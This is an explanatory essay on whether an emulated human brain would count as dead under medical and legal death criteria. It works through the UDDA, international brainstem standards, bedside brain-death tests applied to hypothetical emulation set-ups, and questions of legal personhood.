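# Would an emulated human brain count as dead? Death criteria and the moral status of brain emulations

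## What are the criteria for death, and what is an emulated brain?

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough that running it reproduces how that brain works and, if the idea is sound, the person's memories and intelligence. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The criteria for death are the physical conditions doctors and courts use to determine that someone has died. Many countries recognise two: the end of circulation and breathing, and the end of brain function. Both were written with human bodies in mind. An emulation would have no heart, lungs or living neurons, so anyone who applied the criteria literally would have to count it as dead, even while it was holding a conversation.

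The reasoning behind that verdict has four steps:

1. Whoever lacks circulation and breathing, or lacks all brain function, is dead.
2. An emulation lacks all of these.
3. So an emulation is dead.
4. The dead do not have the moral status of living persons.

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. If all four hold, an emulation does not have moral status either.

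This argument is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have defended it at length in print. Step 1 simplifies American law, step 2 extends that law to a machine, and step 4 relies on an ordinary assumption about corpses. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton 2025), a history of the American debate, distinguishes biological death, the process that ends with the body no longer functioning as a unit, from "social-practical" death, a legal and cultural status that changes a person's rights. Steps 1 to 3 draw on physiology, but step 4 requires the social-practical sense, so the argument may shift between two meanings of "dead."

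The argument can also be run in reverse. Calling a thinking thing dead sounds absurd, so someone convinced that an emulation thinks would reject step 3. Step 2 looks like a plain description of the hardware, so they would reject step 1 and conclude that the criteria are wrong, at least for this case.

Philosophers have tested death criteria on unusual cases for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, surgeons in the 1960s and 1970s kept the isolated brains and heads of monkeys supplied with blood, and some writers conclude that a person whose brain survived this way with some awareness would still be alive. Emulation is a much bigger step because it does away with the living brain as well as the body.

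One objection to the brain criterion is perhaps closer to the case of emulation. Critics argue that if a machine could take over the brain's work of coordinating the body, losing the brain's function would be neither necessary nor sufficient for death. Defenders reply that no substitute could relate those bodily functions to us as organisms in the way the brain does. But this dispute is about coordinating a body, which a bare emulation doesn't have.

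### From the ventilator to the UDDA

For most of history, a patient who met either the circulatory or the brain criterion for death soon met the other. A brain without blood dies, and a body whose brain no longer drives breathing soon loses its heartbeat. A doctor who found no response, breath or pulse for some minutes therefore did not need to decide which organ mattered. Mechanical ventilation changed this in the 1950s. A ventilator moves air through the lungs and so keeps the blood oxygenated, which means the heart can go on beating in a patient whose brain has stopped working altogether.

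In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that this condition, then known as irreversible coma, should count as death. Its signs included absent brainstem reflexes, no breathing without a ventilator and a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). The reasons were largely practical. Clinton notes that the committee cited the burden on patients and families and the cost to hospitals, and surgeons were beginning to want hearts for transplantation. A doctor who disconnected the ventilator or removed the heart risked a homicide charge. When surgeons in Virginia took Bruce Tucker's heart in May 1968 without his family's consent, the family sued for wrongful death. A court cleared the surgeons in 1972 on the ground that he had already been dead.

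The brain criterion began as a way to decide what doctors were permitted to do with one kind of patient, and the philosophical justifications mostly came later. This history gives some reason to doubt that the criterion is a discovery about everything that could ever be alive.

Kansas passed the first statute recognising brain death in 1970. Other states followed with different wordings, and by 1980 lawyers worried that the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981 (UDDA), a model law for states to copy, was meant to end this inconsistency. Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" (the circulatory criterion) or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" (the whole-brain criterion). Doctors must make the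 determination by accepted medical standards. Clinton counts thirty-seven states where the act is now law.

The drafters deliberately left out any account of what death is. The presidential commission that backed the act worried that further philosophical clarification might reduce support for it. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number". An emulation is about as unusual a case as there could be. If the commission was content with a text that worked for nearly every patient, one should not read much into how that text applies to a machine.

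Molina Pérez (2022) also points out, in *Brain death debates*, that the act uses "cessation of functions" in two conflicting senses, which directly affects step 2. In one sense, a function has ceased once the organ no longer performs it spontaneously, so a patient whose brainstem no longer drives breathing counts as having lost that brain function even though a ventilator does the breathing. In the other, a function has ceased only if no machine performs it either, so a patient whose heart has stopped counts as alive while a pump circulates their blood.

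If we applied to the whole brain the standard that doctors already apply to the heart, a computer that carried out a brain's functions might count as artificial support, and the functions would not have ceased. In the stricter sense, step 2 holds. Molina Pérez does not take the heart standard this far, but he suggests that future devices might support or replace functions that cognition needs, and that this could move the threshold of irreversibility.

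An attempt to revise the act has stalled. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, began the work in 2020 and suspended it in late September 2023 (NYU Langone Health, 2023). In *By Statute or by Common Law?*, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who had led the drafting committee, confirmed the pause. Clinton attributes the failure to divisions over principle that the original act had concealed. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on her article, traces the deadlock more specifically to evidence that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death, which undercut the scientific rationale of 1981.

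There is no sign that drafting has resumed. In December 2025 Clinton still described the pause as indefinite, and the American changes of 2026 affect how organ donors are handled but do not alter the definition of death. LEX 18's *What Kentucky's new organ donation law means for patients and families* describes a state law that requires medical teams to stop organ recovery if the patient shows signs of life. New national transplant rules, due to take effect on 18 November, will let donation teams speak to families earlier, according to NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026).

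### Where other countries draw the line

Since the 1970s, British doctors have used the brainstem criterion, which defines death as the irreversible loss of brainstem function, and with it consciousness and breathing. The brainstem is the lower part of the brain, which regulates wakefulness and drives breathing. Under Britain's 2025 code of practice, the loss of circulation still establishes death, but only because the brainstem stops working without blood. Britain therefore has one standard that can be met in two ways, whereas the UDDA has two separate standards.

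India also recognises brainstem death, under its 1994 transplantation act, and in 2026 its national transplant organisation issued the country's first comprehensive guidelines for certifying it. *Brain Stem Death* (Debroy, 2026) defines it as the "permanent and irreversible" cessation of all brainstem functions. A patient in that state is legally dead even while their heart still beats with ventilator support.

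Canada has gone furthest towards a single definition of death. In *A brain-based definition of death and criteria for its determination*, Shemie, Wilson and colleagues (2023) define death as the permanent cessation of brain function, with no consciousness of any kind, no brainstem reflexes and no independent breathing. Under this definition, doctors may disregard leftover cell activity, such as hormone release from the pituitary gland, but they may not declare death "if there is any level of consciousness remaining".

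That last clause is a problem for the four-step argument because it shows that doctors do not all accept step 1. A doctor who followed the Canadian guideline and believed an emulation was conscious could not declare it dead, even if it had no circulation or breathing. Under a literal reading of the UDDA, that belief would make no difference. The guideline was written for human patients, so the clause is not evidence that it would extend to a computer.

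Whether a person is legally dead can depend even on which US state they are in. Doctors declared Jahi McMath dead under California law in 2013 on neurologic grounds, and she was declared dead again under New Jersey law in 2018 on circulatory grounds. New Jersey lets people with a religious objection opt out of being declared dead on neurologic grounds, which *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes as the most notable American departure from the UDDA.

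### Definition, criterion and test

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard, distinguish between definitions, criteria and tests. A definition states what death is, for instance the loss of the integrated functioning of the organism as a whole. A criterion is a physical condition that marks when death has happened, such as the end of all brain function. A test is how a doctor checks the criterion, such as seeing whether the patient breathes without the ventilator's help.

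The levels do not always match. For example, the bedside tests do not check every brain function, and some patients who test as dead still release hormones under the brain's control. This is one reason critics wanted the UDDA revised.

Step 1 of the argument treats a criterion for death as a definition of death. A criterion can be reliable without being what death consists in. For example, an empty petrol tank reliably indicates that a petrol car won't start, but a lack of petrol is no guide to whether an electric car will. To conclude that an emulation is dead because it meets the criterion, one would also have to show that the definition behind the criterion covers emulations.

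Whether an emulated brain counts as dead depends on the definition of death. If death happens only to organisms, an emulation may be neither alive nor dead, but if death is the end of a mind, an emulation that thinks seems to be alive. The higher-brain criterion, under which a person dies when they irreversibly lose the capacity for consciousness, best fits the second definition, but no legal system has adopted it.

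### Irreversible and permanent

A loss is irreversible if nothing can undo it, and permanent if it will not reverse itself and nobody will intervene to reverse it. The difference matters in organ donation, for example when a patient has refused resuscitation and their heart stops after doctors withdraw life support. A bypass machine could perhaps restart the circulation, so the loss is not yet physically irreversible. But nobody is going to use the machine, so the loss is permanent once the chance of a spontaneous restart has passed.

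In practice surgeons usually wait five minutes. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, cite a large study of patients taken off life support in which the latest spontaneous return of heart activity came after 4 minutes and 20 seconds. Critics answer that a decision not to intervene may justify declaring death but cannot make somebody dead. They have a point, since otherwise one of two patients in the same physical state could be dead and the other alive only because one had signed a form refusing intervention.

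"Irreversible" is ambiguous. Molina Pérez distinguishes absolute irreversibility, which no present or future technology could overcome, from relative irreversibility, which depends on the means available at a given time and place. Most cardiac arrests were irreversible in the relative sense in the nineteenth century, and many no longer are. In 2019 researchers pumped fluid through pigs' brains four hours after decapitation and found neurons that still responded to electrical stimulation. These responses fall far short of a working brain, but they make it harder to say when the loss of brain function becomes absolutely irreversible.

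Specialists are moving towards defining death as a "permanent" rather than an "irreversible" loss of function. Procaccio and colleagues surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries in two rounds and counted a statement as agreed when at least 75 per cent supported it. The panel agreed that death should be defined as the permanent absence of brain function, which Procaccio and colleagues consider a reason to revise laws that still refer to irreversibility. The panel did not agree on a worldwide definition. More than four-fifths of its members had published on deceased organ donation, so the result is better evidence of where donation medicine is heading than of wider agreement.

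The choice between "irreversible" and "permanent" would matter a good deal if emulation became possible. If running a preserved brain as software counted as restoring its function, which is a large assumption, some losses that doctors now call irreversible would be irreversible only with today's technology. Whether they were permanent would depend on whether anyone later emulated the brain.

### What an emulation is, and how someone might make one

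In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe their subject as a "hypothetical future simulation of the human brain". People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful for questions about death. A simulation may imitate only some features of a system. For example, a chatbot trained on a dead man's letters could write much as he did without containing anything that corresponds to his neurons.

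An emulation is a model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain. Its states correspond to the brain's states and cause one another in the corresponding way, and this process produces its behaviour. A conversation alone might not distinguish an emulation from a system that only imitates the same behaviour. The definition does not specify whether the model must represent whole neurons, the connections between them or the molecules inside them, and it does not guarantee that an emulation would feel anything.

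The proposed route begins with preserving the brain of the source person, whom the emulation would copy. *Biostasis* (McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods. Pure cryopreservation fills the tissue with protective chemicals and cools it to a glass-like state without ice crystals. Aldehyde fixation locks proteins in place with chemicals such as formaldehyde, which preserves the fine structure very well but alters the molecules. Technicians can then cool the fixed brain for longer storage.

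The quality of preservation depends heavily on how quickly it is done, because a brain without circulation deteriorates and its blood vessels become hard to fill with preservative. If too much structure is lost, repairing the brain would no longer bring back the original person, a limit that some writers call information-theoretic death. Several of the authors work for organisations that develop or promote preservation, but they acknowledge that revival is highly theoretical, and they do not address which brain structures have to survive.

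The usual proposal for the next step, scanning, is to cut the preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photograph each one under an electron microscope, which destroys the brain. In the modelling stage, software traces each neuron and its connections through the images. Researchers then have to estimate how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds, much of which still images do not show. Errors at this stage could produce a model that behaves incorrectly even if its wiring is correct.

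Running the model means computing, moment by moment, how every modelled neuron responds to the others. The model also needs sensory input and a body to control, so designers would probably connect it to a body simulated in software or to a robot.

McKenzie and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that lets a team start preservation before a health professional has pronounced legal death after cardiac arrest. A person emulated by this route would therefore have been legally dead before preservation began, and the scan would have destroyed their brain before the emulation first ran.

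## What would the medical tests for death show in an emulation?

The literal argument assumes that an emulation has no brain function. Doctors don't assume this about a patient. They follow a set procedure to find out, and we can ask what would happen if they followed it with an emulation. The result depends on what the emulation is connected to, so take one emulation, accurate down to the brainstem, in four set-ups:

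- The bare model runs on a computer without any body. Engineers feed speech into its modelled hearing nerves and decode the speech it tries to produce, so it can hold a conversation.
- With a simulated body, the same model controls a detailed software body that has eyes, a throat, lungs, a heart and blood.
- With a robot, the model controls a machine that has cameras, microphones, touch and balance sensors, and motorised eyes, neck and limbs, but no pupils, eyelids, throat, lungs or blood.
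- The paused emulation is still connected to the robot, but engineers have stopped the computation and stored its last state.

The current American procedure is the American Academy of Neurology's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Practice Guideline* (2023), written with three other medical societies. Teaching materials still use it as their reference, for example *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* by Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues (2026). British doctors follow *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death*, which the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges updated in 2025. The two countries use different criteria but similar bedside tests, according to *Consent to testing for brain death*. Nobody has written rules for diagnosing death in software, so the results given here for an emulation are all inferences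 from the rules for people.

### Could the examination begin?

American doctors must confirm a list of prerequisites before they examine anyone for brain death. The first on the American Academy of Neurology's guideline checklist (2023) is a catastrophic, permanent brain injury with an identified cause, of a kind known to lead to brain death. Brain scans must fit that cause. If the injury came from lack of oxygen, doctors wait at least 24 hours, or 48 for very young children.

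Doctors also check that nothing else is suppressing the brain. The patient's core temperature must be at least 36°C and their systolic blood pressure at least 100 mm Hg. Paralysing drugs must have worn off, and most sedatives need at least five half-lives to clear (a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of a drug).

A working emulation fails the first item because it has no brain injury. It also has no body temperature or blood pressure to measure. The checklist has a box for recording that one or more prerequisites were not met and the evaluation was not completed. So a doctor who followed the procedure exactly would not declare a talking emulation dead, because they would never reach the examination.

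Scanning that destroys the source person's brain would be a catastrophic injury, but to an organ the emulation never had. Counting it as the emulation's injury assumes that the emulation is the source person, which is disputed. Damage to the model, such as a corrupted file that wiped out connections throughout the modelled brain, would fit better as the emulation's injury. Even then, doctors would have no evidence that this kind of damage is permanent, and engineers might reverse it from a backup.

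A more serious objection is that the prerequisites are only safeguards against mistaking a drugged or cold patient for a dead one, and doctors can skip them when death is obvious. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges lists signs, including decapitation and decomposition, that confirm death without any test of reflexes. Decapitation is conclusive because it rules out consciousness and breathing in a human being. Having no brain at all might seem even more conclusive, but in an emulation it doesn't rule out consciousness in the same way, especially if the emulation is answering questions.

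The UDDA also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that some neurologists argue the academy's guideline supplies these standards. In *New definition of brain death adopted*, Indiana's state medical association (ISMA) endorses the guideline as the accepted standard. No accepted standard exists for software, so a doctor could not validly determine that an emulation was dead by neurologic criteria, though this does not show that the emulation is alive.

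### Coma and the brainstem reflexes

If the doctors waived the prerequisites, they would begin by testing for coma with sights, sounds and touch. They would then cause pain, for example by pressing on the bone above the eye, and look for movement in the face or limbs. The bare model would answer when someone spoke to it, and the robot would probably answer and flinch. Any one of these responses would be enough to end the examination, and the doctor would have to record on the American Academy of Neurology's checklist that the patient does not meet the criteria.

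An emulation's responses would not prove that it is conscious. Doctors test responsiveness because they can't observe consciousness directly. In *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, Verheijde, Rady and Potts (2018) argue against using brain death as a criterion for death, partly on the ground that some unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries have hidden awareness. An emulation, conversely, might respond fluently without experiencing anything.

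The doctors next test reflexes that depend on different levels of the brainstem. As Sreedhar and Thomas (2009) explain in *Brain death and the apnea test*, the pupil's response to light tests the midbrain, the top level. Blinking when something touches the cornea, the clear front of the eye, tests the pons, below the midbrain.

Two more tests of the pons use the sense of balance. In one, the doctor turns the patient's head and watches whether the eyes move to compensate. In the other, the doctor runs ice-cold water into the ear, which makes the eyes move if the reflex is intact. Finally, the doctor tries to trigger gagging and coughing, which depend on the medulla at the bottom of the brainstem. British doctors leave out the head-turning test and must carry out the whole set of tests twice.

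A detailed simulated body should show all these reflexes. If a doctor shone a simulated light into a simulated eye, the signal would reach the modelled midbrain and the pupil would shrink. The robot could pass the head-turning test because it has a balance sensor and movable eyes, but it could not gag because it has no throat.

The doctors would also have to check where each response came from. A programmer could easily program a body whose pupils shrink in bright light without any signal from the brain model. Hospital doctors already face a version of this problem, because the spinal cord can move a brain-dead patient's limbs by itself. Doctors don't count those movements as brain function. A ventilator can also trigger itself, which makes the patient seem to be breathing. Similarly, a reflex from the robot's own controller would reveal nothing about the emulation.

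By the standard doctors apply to patients, the bare model's reflexes are untested rather than absent. The model has no eyes, so someone reading the procedure literally might record its pupil reflex as absent. But the American Academy of Neurology lists missing eyes and severe facial injury among the reasons a doctor may be unable to complete the examination, in which case the doctor must order a further test. The British code has a similar rule for cases where doctors cannot examine both eyes.

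### The apnea test

The last bedside test checks whether the brainstem still drives breathing. Rising carbon dioxide in the blood normally makes a person breathe, so doctors let it rise and watch for breaths. American doctors start with a normal arterial carbon dioxide pressure of 35 to 45 mm Hg (or the patient's usual level, if that is higher) and a normal blood pH. They supply extra oxygen to protect the patient and then disconnect the ventilator.

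A patient who takes a single spontaneous breath does not meet the criteria. To confirm apnea, carbon dioxide must reach at least 60 mm Hg and rise at least 20 mm Hg from its starting level, and pH must fall below 7.30, while the patient takes no breath. The British thresholds are equivalent, at 8.0 kilopascals with a rise of 2.7, and doctors must watch for at least five minutes.

In a simulated body with realistic blood chemistry, the modelled brainstem would detect the rise in carbon dioxide and the simulated chest would move. The test as written can't be done on the bare model or the robot, which have no lungs or blood. Engineers could approximate it closely by feeding the modelled carbon dioxide sensors the signal they would receive at 60 mm Hg, then looking for a breathing rhythm in the model's output.

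Doctors already adapt the apnea test for patients on machines. An ECMO machine oxygenates blood outside the body and also removes carbon dioxide, which can keep the carbon dioxide level from rising enough for the test. *The Challenges of Apnea Tests in the Determination of Brain Death* describes a child on ECMO whose doctors reduced the flow of gas through the machine by 0.05 litres a minute every five minutes, which let carbon dioxide build up. Stimulating modelled neurons directly would be a much bigger change to the test, and no guideline allows it, but it would have the same purpose.

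An early emulation might not include a brainstem. It would then fail even the adapted test while it was still talking. It would not be dead under the British definition, which requires the loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. The neurologist Alan Shewmon, whom Verheijde and colleagues cite, points out that some conscious patients with damage to the lower brainstem also lack the drive to breathe.

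A patient may also fail to breathe because the brainstem's command doesn't reach the muscles. Verheijde and colleagues cite an autopsy study of patients diagnosed as brain-dead who did not breathe on the apnea test, 60 per cent of whom had a normal medulla. Tissue that looks normal at autopsy may still have stopped working, so the figure does not show how often the test goes wrong. British doctors require a further test if an injury to the upper spinal cord could explain the lack of breathing. Like a patient with such an injury, the bare model may produce a breathing command but has no way to carry it out.

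### When doctors cannot finish the bedside tests

The American checklist allows three kinds of ancillary test, all of which check for blood flow in the brain. Doctors can inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays, trace a radioactive substance with a scanner or, in adults, use ultrasound.

Suppose the bare model has lost its speech channel. The doctor cannot perform any of the bedside tests, so the checklist requires an ancillary test. The doctor finds no blood and records a result consistent with brain death. This is perhaps the closest the medical procedure comes to supporting the literal argument.

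A doctor would be mistaken to declare an emulation dead because it has no blood flow. The doctor would not have done the test, because there are no arteries to inject and no skull to scan. More importantly, a lack of blood flow is evidence of brain death only because living neurons need blood. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges also recommends ancillary tests only when doctors already strongly suspect that the patient has died.

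An electroencephalogram (EEG) would be more informative. The waves it records come mainly from signals arriving at large numbers of neurons, so software could calculate what an electrode would have recorded from the modelled brain. *What happens in the brain when we die?* (Shlobin, Aru and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard that defines electrical silence as no activity of 2 microvolts or more over 30 minutes. A running emulation would presumably exceed that voltage, and a paused one would produce nothing new to record.

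But doctors are moving away from the EEG as a test for death. Britain no longer recommends it and the American checklist omits it, although Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*, which summarises the same guideline, still includes it. Shlobin and colleagues report a sensitivity of 53 to 80.4 per cent, so the EEG failed to confirm brain death in between a fifth and nearly half of the patients who met the other criteria.

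In the table, "test impossible" means that the set-up lacks a part the doctor would have to stimulate or examine.

| Test | Bare model | Simulated body | Robot | Paused, connected to robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to sight, sound or touch | Function present | Function present | Function present | Function absent |
| Movement in response to pain | Test impossible | Function present | Function present | Function absent |
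| Pupils' response to light | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |
| Blink when something touches the eye | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |
| Eye movement when the head turns | Test impossible | Function present | Function present | Function absent |
| Eye movement after ice water in the ear | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |
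| Gag and cough | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |
| Breathing in the apnea test | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |
| Blood flow in the brain | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |
| Pulse and heart sounds | Test impossible | Function present | Test impossible | Test impossible |

A sceptic might reject the whole simulated-body column because a simulated pupil is not a pupil. This objection is stronger for circulation than for reflexes. A reflex test checks whether an input produces an output, and in the modelled midbrain it does. But simulated blood does not carry oxygen to any living cell.

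The tests would find functions absent only in the paused emulation, which may not meet the prerequisites for testing. Doctors must first exclude reversible causes such as sedation, and a pause is reversible if the engineers can restart the program. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* reaches a different conclusion about cryopreserved people. They would show no response and no breathing, and there is no evidence that anyone could revive them. Engineers could provide that evidence for a paused emulation by restarting it.

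### Why people on heart machines are alive

The circulatory criterion is harder for an emulation to avoid. Even if a doctor can't check its pulse, we know that it has no blood. Under the UDDA, the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing is enough for death.

Yet machines can keep people alive without a working heart or lungs, and nobody thinks these patients are dead. A ventilator can breathe for a patient who can't breathe unaided. During some heart operations, a heart-lung machine oxygenates and pumps the blood while the patient's heart is still, and an artificial heart can pump blood for much longer.

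One explanation is that their blood is still circulating, and it doesn't matter what moves it. This doesn't help an emulation much, because the computer runs a model that needs no blood and so doesn't take over the work of circulation.

Another explanation, used by the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, is that circulation matters because it keeps the brain working. Without circulation, a patient typically loses consciousness within 30 seconds. After the five-minute wait, doctors can conclude that brainstem function has permanently stopped. On this account, an emulation that needs no blood may not be missing anything essential. But doctors developed the account for brains that die without blood, and it supports counting an emulation as alive only if the emulation has brain function.

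### Restarting the circulation of a donor

A dispute over organ donation tests these two explanations. Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* describes some donors who have fatal brain injuries but too much brain function to be brain-dead. Their families agree to withdraw life support, the heart stops, and doctors declare death after the usual wait. In a procedure called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then block the blood vessels to the head and use a pump to restart circulation in the rest of the body. This helps preserve the organs, and the heart may start beating again.

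The American College of Physicians objected in 2021 that the loss of circulation cannot have been irreversible if surgeons restore it minutes later, according to a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024). The college accepted that the patient is still dead, but only because the surgeons have caused brain death by cutting off the brain's blood supply. Nader Moazami and other transplant surgeons maintain in a published rebuttal, described in Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method*, that the procedure complies with both the legal definition of death and the "dead donor rule", under which surgeons may remove vital organs only from the dead.

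The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, approved the first national rules for the procedure on 6 November 2026, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). The rules are due to take effect on 6 December.

The federal agency that oversees the network had asked for a response after reports that blood seemed to have reached some donors' brains. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported these cases, said teams had seen signs of life. Under the new rules, surgeons should also cut the blocked vessels above the clamps, so that any blood that gets past them drains out of the head. The rules also discourage paralysing drugs, which could hide a donor's movements.

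Critics told NPR that most surgeons already both clamp and cut the vessels, and Morgan doubts the policy adds much protection. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects, more fundamentally, that surgeons are taking organs from people who are "no longer dead". Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency, considers the procedure ethical and says it is safe if surgeons do it properly.

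Ross applies the circulatory criterion literally. If losing circulation made the donor dead, a donor whose circulation is restored no longer meets the criterion. The new safeguards make more sense if circulation matters because the brain depends on it. Surgeons accept a beating heart but try to keep blood out of the head, because a donor whose brain recovered might be alive. The British code likewise allows surgeons to restore circulation to part of the body provided that no blood reaches the brain.

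This gives some support to the second explanation, but not enough to show that an emulation would be alive. Defenders of the procedure must hold that circulation without brain function is not enough for life, but that doesn't imply that brain function without circulation is enough.

### What counts as a brain function?

The bedside tests miss some brain functions, including those of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hormones and body temperature. One of its hormones makes the kidneys retain water. If the supply fails, the patient may pass large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. This often happens in brain death, but some patients still regulate the hormone. Verheijde and colleagues cite evidence that patients who meet the bedside criteria can keep or regain regulation of hormones, temperature and automatic functions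 such as blood pressure.

If the UDDA's "all functions" is taken literally, these patients are not dead under the whole-brain criterion, but doctors declare them dead anyway. The British code does not require every neurological function to stop, on the grounds that the remaining functions are not signs of consciousness. ISMA quotes David Greer, who helped write the American guideline, explaining brain death as the absence of "any clinical signs of brain function". This standard is narrower than the UDDA's wording, and the critics are right to point out the difference.

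It is hard to claim under either standard that a working emulation has no brain function. If the standard is clinical signs, the emulation shows one whenever it answers a question. If the standard is every brain function, its modelled memory, speech and breathing control could all count, even though its hypothalamus releases no real hormones. One could deny that these are brain functions by adding the premise that only living tissue can have them, but the bedside tests do not check for living tissue.

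A 2019 experiment at Yale on the brains of dead pigs shows why living tissue is poor evidence of brain function. The researchers obtained 32 brains from a slaughterhouse. Their system, BrainEx, pumped an oxygen-carrying blood substitute through the vessels at body temperature for six hours. The treated brains kept more of their structure and lost fewer cells than untreated ones. The tissue consumed oxygen and glucose, the blood vessels responded to drugs, and neurons still responded to stimulation. But the researchers recorded no organised electrical activity across the whole brain, of the kind that would accompany awareness.

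The experiment shows that many cells in a brain can work while the brain as a whole does not. It doesn't show that organised activity was impossible to restore, because the blood substitute contained a drug that suppresses the firing of neurons, and the team was ready to use anaesthetics and cooling if such activity appeared.

An emulation would have the opposite combination, with organised activity in the model but no living cells. The pig brains suggest that living cells are not sufficient for brain function. We cannot learn from the medical tests whether living cells are necessary, because every patient ever tested had them.

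## Can the law declare dead something that was never alive?

The literal argument is based on what an emulation lacks, but American law defines death as a loss of functions. Under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), "an individual who has sustained" the irreversible cessation of either set of functions is dead. State law follows this wording closely, and the Maine Legislature's *Determination of death* (1983) copies the sentence word for word. The draft revision, the Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), rearranges the sentence but keeps "individual" and "has sustained". No court seems to have applied these words to software, so any conclusion about an emulation is an inference from the wording.

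### Lacking a function and losing one

A heartbeat can't cease in something that never had one, just as someone who has never smoked can't quit smoking. "Has sustained" adds that the loss must have happened to the individual who had the function, as when someone sustains an injury. An emulation has had no circulation since it first ran, so it has not lost any.

The drafters' prefatory note helps explain why lack and loss are easy to confuse. Under the older common law, death was the cessation of all vital functions, and doctors demonstrated it by "an absence of spontaneous respiratory and cardiac functions". In a human patient, absence is excellent evidence of cessation, because the patient must have had these functions to be alive. An emulation never had them, so their absence is not evidence that they ceased. Step 1 of the literal argument (whoever lacks the functions is dead) treats this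 evidence as the rule.

Brain function is a harder case, because an emulation arguably has some. If the modelled brain's activity counts as brain function, that function is still going on. If it doesn't count, perhaps because only living tissue can have brain functions, the emulation never had any to lose. Either way, no brain function has ceased in a running emulation. Only an emulation that had run and then stopped could have lost any, and that is a separate question.

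The act presumably covers only situations in which somebody may have died, even though its prefatory note describes it as covering death "in all situations". If it applied to everything, inanimate objects would be legally dead because they have no pulse.

The word "individual" narrows the act further. The drafters chose it over "person" because uniform acts usually use it to mean a human being, whereas the law sometimes counts a corporation as a person. An earlier model law from the American Bar Association referred to "a human body". So the UDDA doesn't cover companies, and it probably doesn't cover an emulation either, unless the emulation counts as a human being.

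"Not alive" is therefore a much wider category than "dead", which applies only to what was once alive. It includes stones, companies and ordinary software as well as corpses. The UDDA gives no ground for calling a running emulation either dead or alive. A defender of the literal argument could instead claim that an emulation has no moral status because it is not alive. This would need a new defence, because step 4 relied on what people assume about the dead.

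### If the emulation is the source person

A better reply is that the emulation did once have a heartbeat, because it continues the life of the source person, who had a heart, lungs and a brain. Philosophers dispute whether an emulation could be the same person as its source. In the usual scenario, doctors pronounced the source person dead after cardiac arrest, and the scan then destroyed the brain. If the emulation is that person, its circulation has ceased, and the circulatory criterion seems to make it dead even while it is talking.

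Even if the running model showed that the loss of brain function was reversible, the person would still count as dead under the UDDA, because irreversible loss of circulation and breathing is enough on its own, and nobody has restored the circulation.

People who hope to survive as emulations face an awkward result. If the emulation is only a copy, it was never alive in the relevant sense, so it isn't dead. But if the source person has survived as the emulation, that person seems to be legally dead.

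They have perhaps two replies. They could argue that the loss of circulation was not irreversible, because engineers might one day connect the emulation to a living body with a heart. That depends on a technology even more speculative than emulation. Or they could argue that the emulation is the same *person* as the source but not the same *human being*, so the person survived when the human being died. But if "individual" means a human being, the emulation is then no longer an individual under the act, and it can't claim the legal standing of the human being whose life it says it continues.

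The law can count a living, talking person as dead. In 2013 an Ohio court told Donald Miller, who had turned up alive after being declared dead in 1994, that he was still legally dead because state law barred reversing such a declaration after three years. His case involved the rules for missing people rather than the UDDA, but it shows that legal death can depend on records and deadlines. Nobody would infer from the ruling that Miller had no thoughts or feelings.

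### Does having brain function make someone a person?

The brain criterion might also be used to decide what counts as a natural person, meaning a human being who holds legal rights. If a natural person ceases to exist in law when their brain function ends, perhaps anything with the right brain function, including an accurate emulation, is a natural person.

The closest published argument concerns brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of neural tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells. Lavazza and Pizzetti (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids as a new legal and ethical challenge*, asked what legal protection organoids should have. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2023), in *The legal personhood of human brain organoids*, reconstruct one of their arguments as follows:

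1. In many countries, a natural person's life legally ends when the heart irreversibly stops beating or the brain irreversibly stops all neural activity.
2. A brain organoid could produce the relevant neural activity.
3. So such an organoid would be alive as a natural person.

Kataoka and colleagues know of no other argument that organoids could be natural persons. Lavazza and Pizzetti themselves conclude, more cautiously, that organoids seem to have no special rights beyond those that apply to human biological material, but that a sentient organoid might have a claim to moral status and the law might have to adapt to that claim.

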